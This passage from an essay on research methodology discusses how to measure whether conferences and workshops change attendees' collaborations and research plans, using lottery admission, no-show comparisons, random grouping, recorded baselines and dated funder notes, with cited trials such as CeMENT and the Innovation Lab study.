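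The result would apply to borderline applicants, who may gain more or less than the people the organisers most want. One attendee, a molecular biologist, raised this objection in the discussion of the survey and suggested accepting 30 people too many, then excluding 30 at random. The attendee also noted that this could remove speakers and volunteers, and that rejection can put people off the whole community. Discouraging people is an ethical problem, and it also biases the result. If losing the draw makes people give up, the conference will look better than it would compared with holding no conference.

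Conference organisers could choose the people they can't do without and draw lots for the remaining places. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany does something similar with research grants. A panel rejects weak proposals and awards half the money to the strongest, then a lottery among the rest allocates the other half, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*.

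When there are more good applicants than places, some will miss out however they are chosen. The head of the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, reported that rejected applicants were more accepting of the outcome after it introduced a lottery, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). In Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, many award-holders argue that competitive funding already contains "hidden randomness", though they have less reason to object to it than rejected applicants do.

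Funders' lotteries also show how long evidence can take to collect. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues studied a New Zealand scheme that randomly chooses which short-listed medical researchers to fund. They followed 88 people for an average of 3.8 years, and the results were inconclusive. Philip Clarke, one of the team, described the study to HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, as a proof of concept.

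The British Academy's scheme is much larger. About 60 per cent of applicants pass its quality threshold, so about 660 of the 1,100 applications in the latest round would have entered a single draw. But the academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to see what the research produced (British Academy, *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025).

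### Two lotteries for workshops

The economists behind the CeMENT mentoring workshops admitted applicants by lottery because they had struggled to evaluate an earlier programme, whose organisers handpicked participants from top universities (Communications of the ACM). Ginther and Na followed 512 applicants in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (2021). They estimate that attending gave a woman about three more co-authors before the tenure decision, an increase of 51 per cent.

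Hardly any of those co-authors came from the workshop. Ginther and Na traced only 20 papers to collaborations among participants and mentors, out of more than 3,000 that the applicants published before tenure. Counting only joint papers between attendees would have missed almost the whole effect. The workshop seems to have given participants advice that they used to find co-authors elsewhere.

Some of the women who lost the draw attended later, as 60 of the 83 who applied again eventually got in. Ginther and Na accounted for this by using each woman's first draw as an instrument for whether she ever attended. The two groups also differed slightly at the start, possibly because the organisers later gave past applicants another chance, and the estimates adjust for these differences.

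In *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023) tested an event closer to a research workshop. They chose 95 early-career medical researchers from the better-rated applicants, not the borderline ones. Half could attend a five-day "Innovation Lab" on opioid misuse or lifestyle change, where participants formed teams and drafted proposals. The others carried on as usual.

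Over the 21 months after the labs, the number of co-authors grew about as much among people who had lost the draw as among those who had won it. Yet the labs were a success by the standards most organisers use. Participants formed 12 teams, seven of which won pilot funding, and 86 per cent of those who gave feedback at the end expected the lab to help their work.

People assigned to the labs reported more grant applications, but only when Hawk and colleagues counted missing answers as zero, and the control group had more missing answers. The trial could detect only a medium-sized effect, and 21 months may be too short for a new team to publish. A study as large and long as CeMENT's might have found an effect here too.

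More than half of the people who began an application stopped at the consent form, and Hawk and colleagues suspect that the prospect of a lottery put them off. Those who stay may be the people with the least to lose from missing the event.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at four-day workshops, ran a small randomised trial in 2012, but its next study had no control group. Keys explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that choosing attendees by lottery would have meant finding people who wanted to come and then keeping some of them away for a year. A waiting list is less unfair because everyone eventually attends. But the comparison ends when the second group attends, which is probably too soon to see a change of research topic.

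### People who accepted and stayed away

Organisers can compare attendees with people who accepted a place but didn't come, which avoids having to turn anyone away. Fodor and Tidmarsh contacted such people for their survey, but there were far too few to analyse separately. One of the survey's organisers suggested pooling no-shows from all the movement's conferences over several years.

The bias depends on why people stayed away. People who missed the gathering because of a cancelled flight or a sick child are a much better guide to what attendees would have done had they not attended than people who cancelled because a project was going well or they had lost interest in the subject. Organisers should ask for the reason at the time of cancellation, before anyone knows what happened next, and analyse the accidental absences separately.

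Participants in this test give up almost nothing except some privacy, but privacy can still be an obstacle. The Gordon conferences' managers, for example, would not release the names of people who had declined.

### Random groups within the meeting

Randomly assigning people to discussion groups takes little effort and excludes nobody. Organisers should tell participants about this in advance. At Harvard, the organisers told applicants that the event would be studied and that data would be collected on who interacted with whom.

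Like the Harvard experiment, this design can test the effect of particular encounters but not of the meeting as a whole. A small meeting also provides few useful pairs. Eight groups of ten contain only 360 pairs who share a group. At the Harvard rates, those pairs would produce about 0.6 joint applications if the groups had no effect and about one if they did. The organisers would do better to measure something more common, such as whether two people speak again within three months.

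People who attend can also pass ideas to people who don't after the meeting, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018), in *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*, describe a way around this at the University of Florida. They matched similar research communities, randomly chose one from each pair, and paid two investigators in it who had not recently worked together to start a collaboration. A conference could similarly invite people from randomly chosen laboratories and then follow everyone in those laboratories. But 80 people from 20 laboratories give only 20 independent units, so the study needs many more people.

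### Plans written down beforehand

Testing a claim about research direction requires a record of what people meant to work on before they arrived. The Harvard competition created one almost by accident, because every applicant described a medical problem in up to 250 words before the symposium. The organisers said that final proposals could be "somewhat or entirely different". An analyst could check how many people changed their problem, and whether the new problem was closer to the posters in their own room than to those in other rooms.

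Fodor and Tidmarsh asked people before and after the conference to describe their plans for improving the world, but found no interpretable pattern in the answers. Answers in a fixed format would be easier to compare. Organisers might ask how many days a month each person expects to spend on each of ten topics over the next year, then ask a year later how many they actually spent. People who don't know who attended should do any scoring.

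The question should also be one that attendees could answer differently after the event. Participants in the Innovation Lab trial rated themselves so ready to collaborate at the start that a lab could hardly have raised their scores. Similarly, if attendees already spend all their time on the workshop's subject, their answers can't show an increase, though the organisers still learn something useful about whom they invited.

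Baselines have their own biases, since writing down a plan may make people more likely to stick to it, and applicants may describe the plans they think organisers want. A baseline also needs a comparison group. Keys found that people were happier and more motivated a year after a CFAR workshop, but notes that they might have improved anyway, particularly if they had signed up at an unusually low point. The main drawback of a baseline is the time it takes, and each extra question gives people another reason not to reply.

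### Decisions with dates on them

A test of a claim about a field's agenda should follow the people who control money and jobs. A workshop may have only three or four of them, too few for a statistical test to help. Organisers could ask each of them to write a note before travelling that lists the topics they plan to fund or hire for, roughly how much they expect to spend, and what might change their mind. They could write a second note within a month of the meeting and a third when they make a decision.

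The funder that sent two people to Puerto Rico left an unusually good record of this kind because it published its reasoning as it went along. Most funders don't publish theirs. Their notes may name applicants or reveal how colleagues voted, so an independent archivist might have to hold them for some years. Officials also write memos to justify decisions, and a memo may credit arguments heard at a workshop for a decision that the largest donor requested. A note written before the meeting helps to catch this, because it shows whether the donor's wishes were already in the plan.

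Organisers should collect these notes from every funder who attends, including those who change nothing. If they wait until a funder changes course and ask only that funder why, they will have a persuasive account of one change but won't know how often the workshop left funders' plans unchanged.
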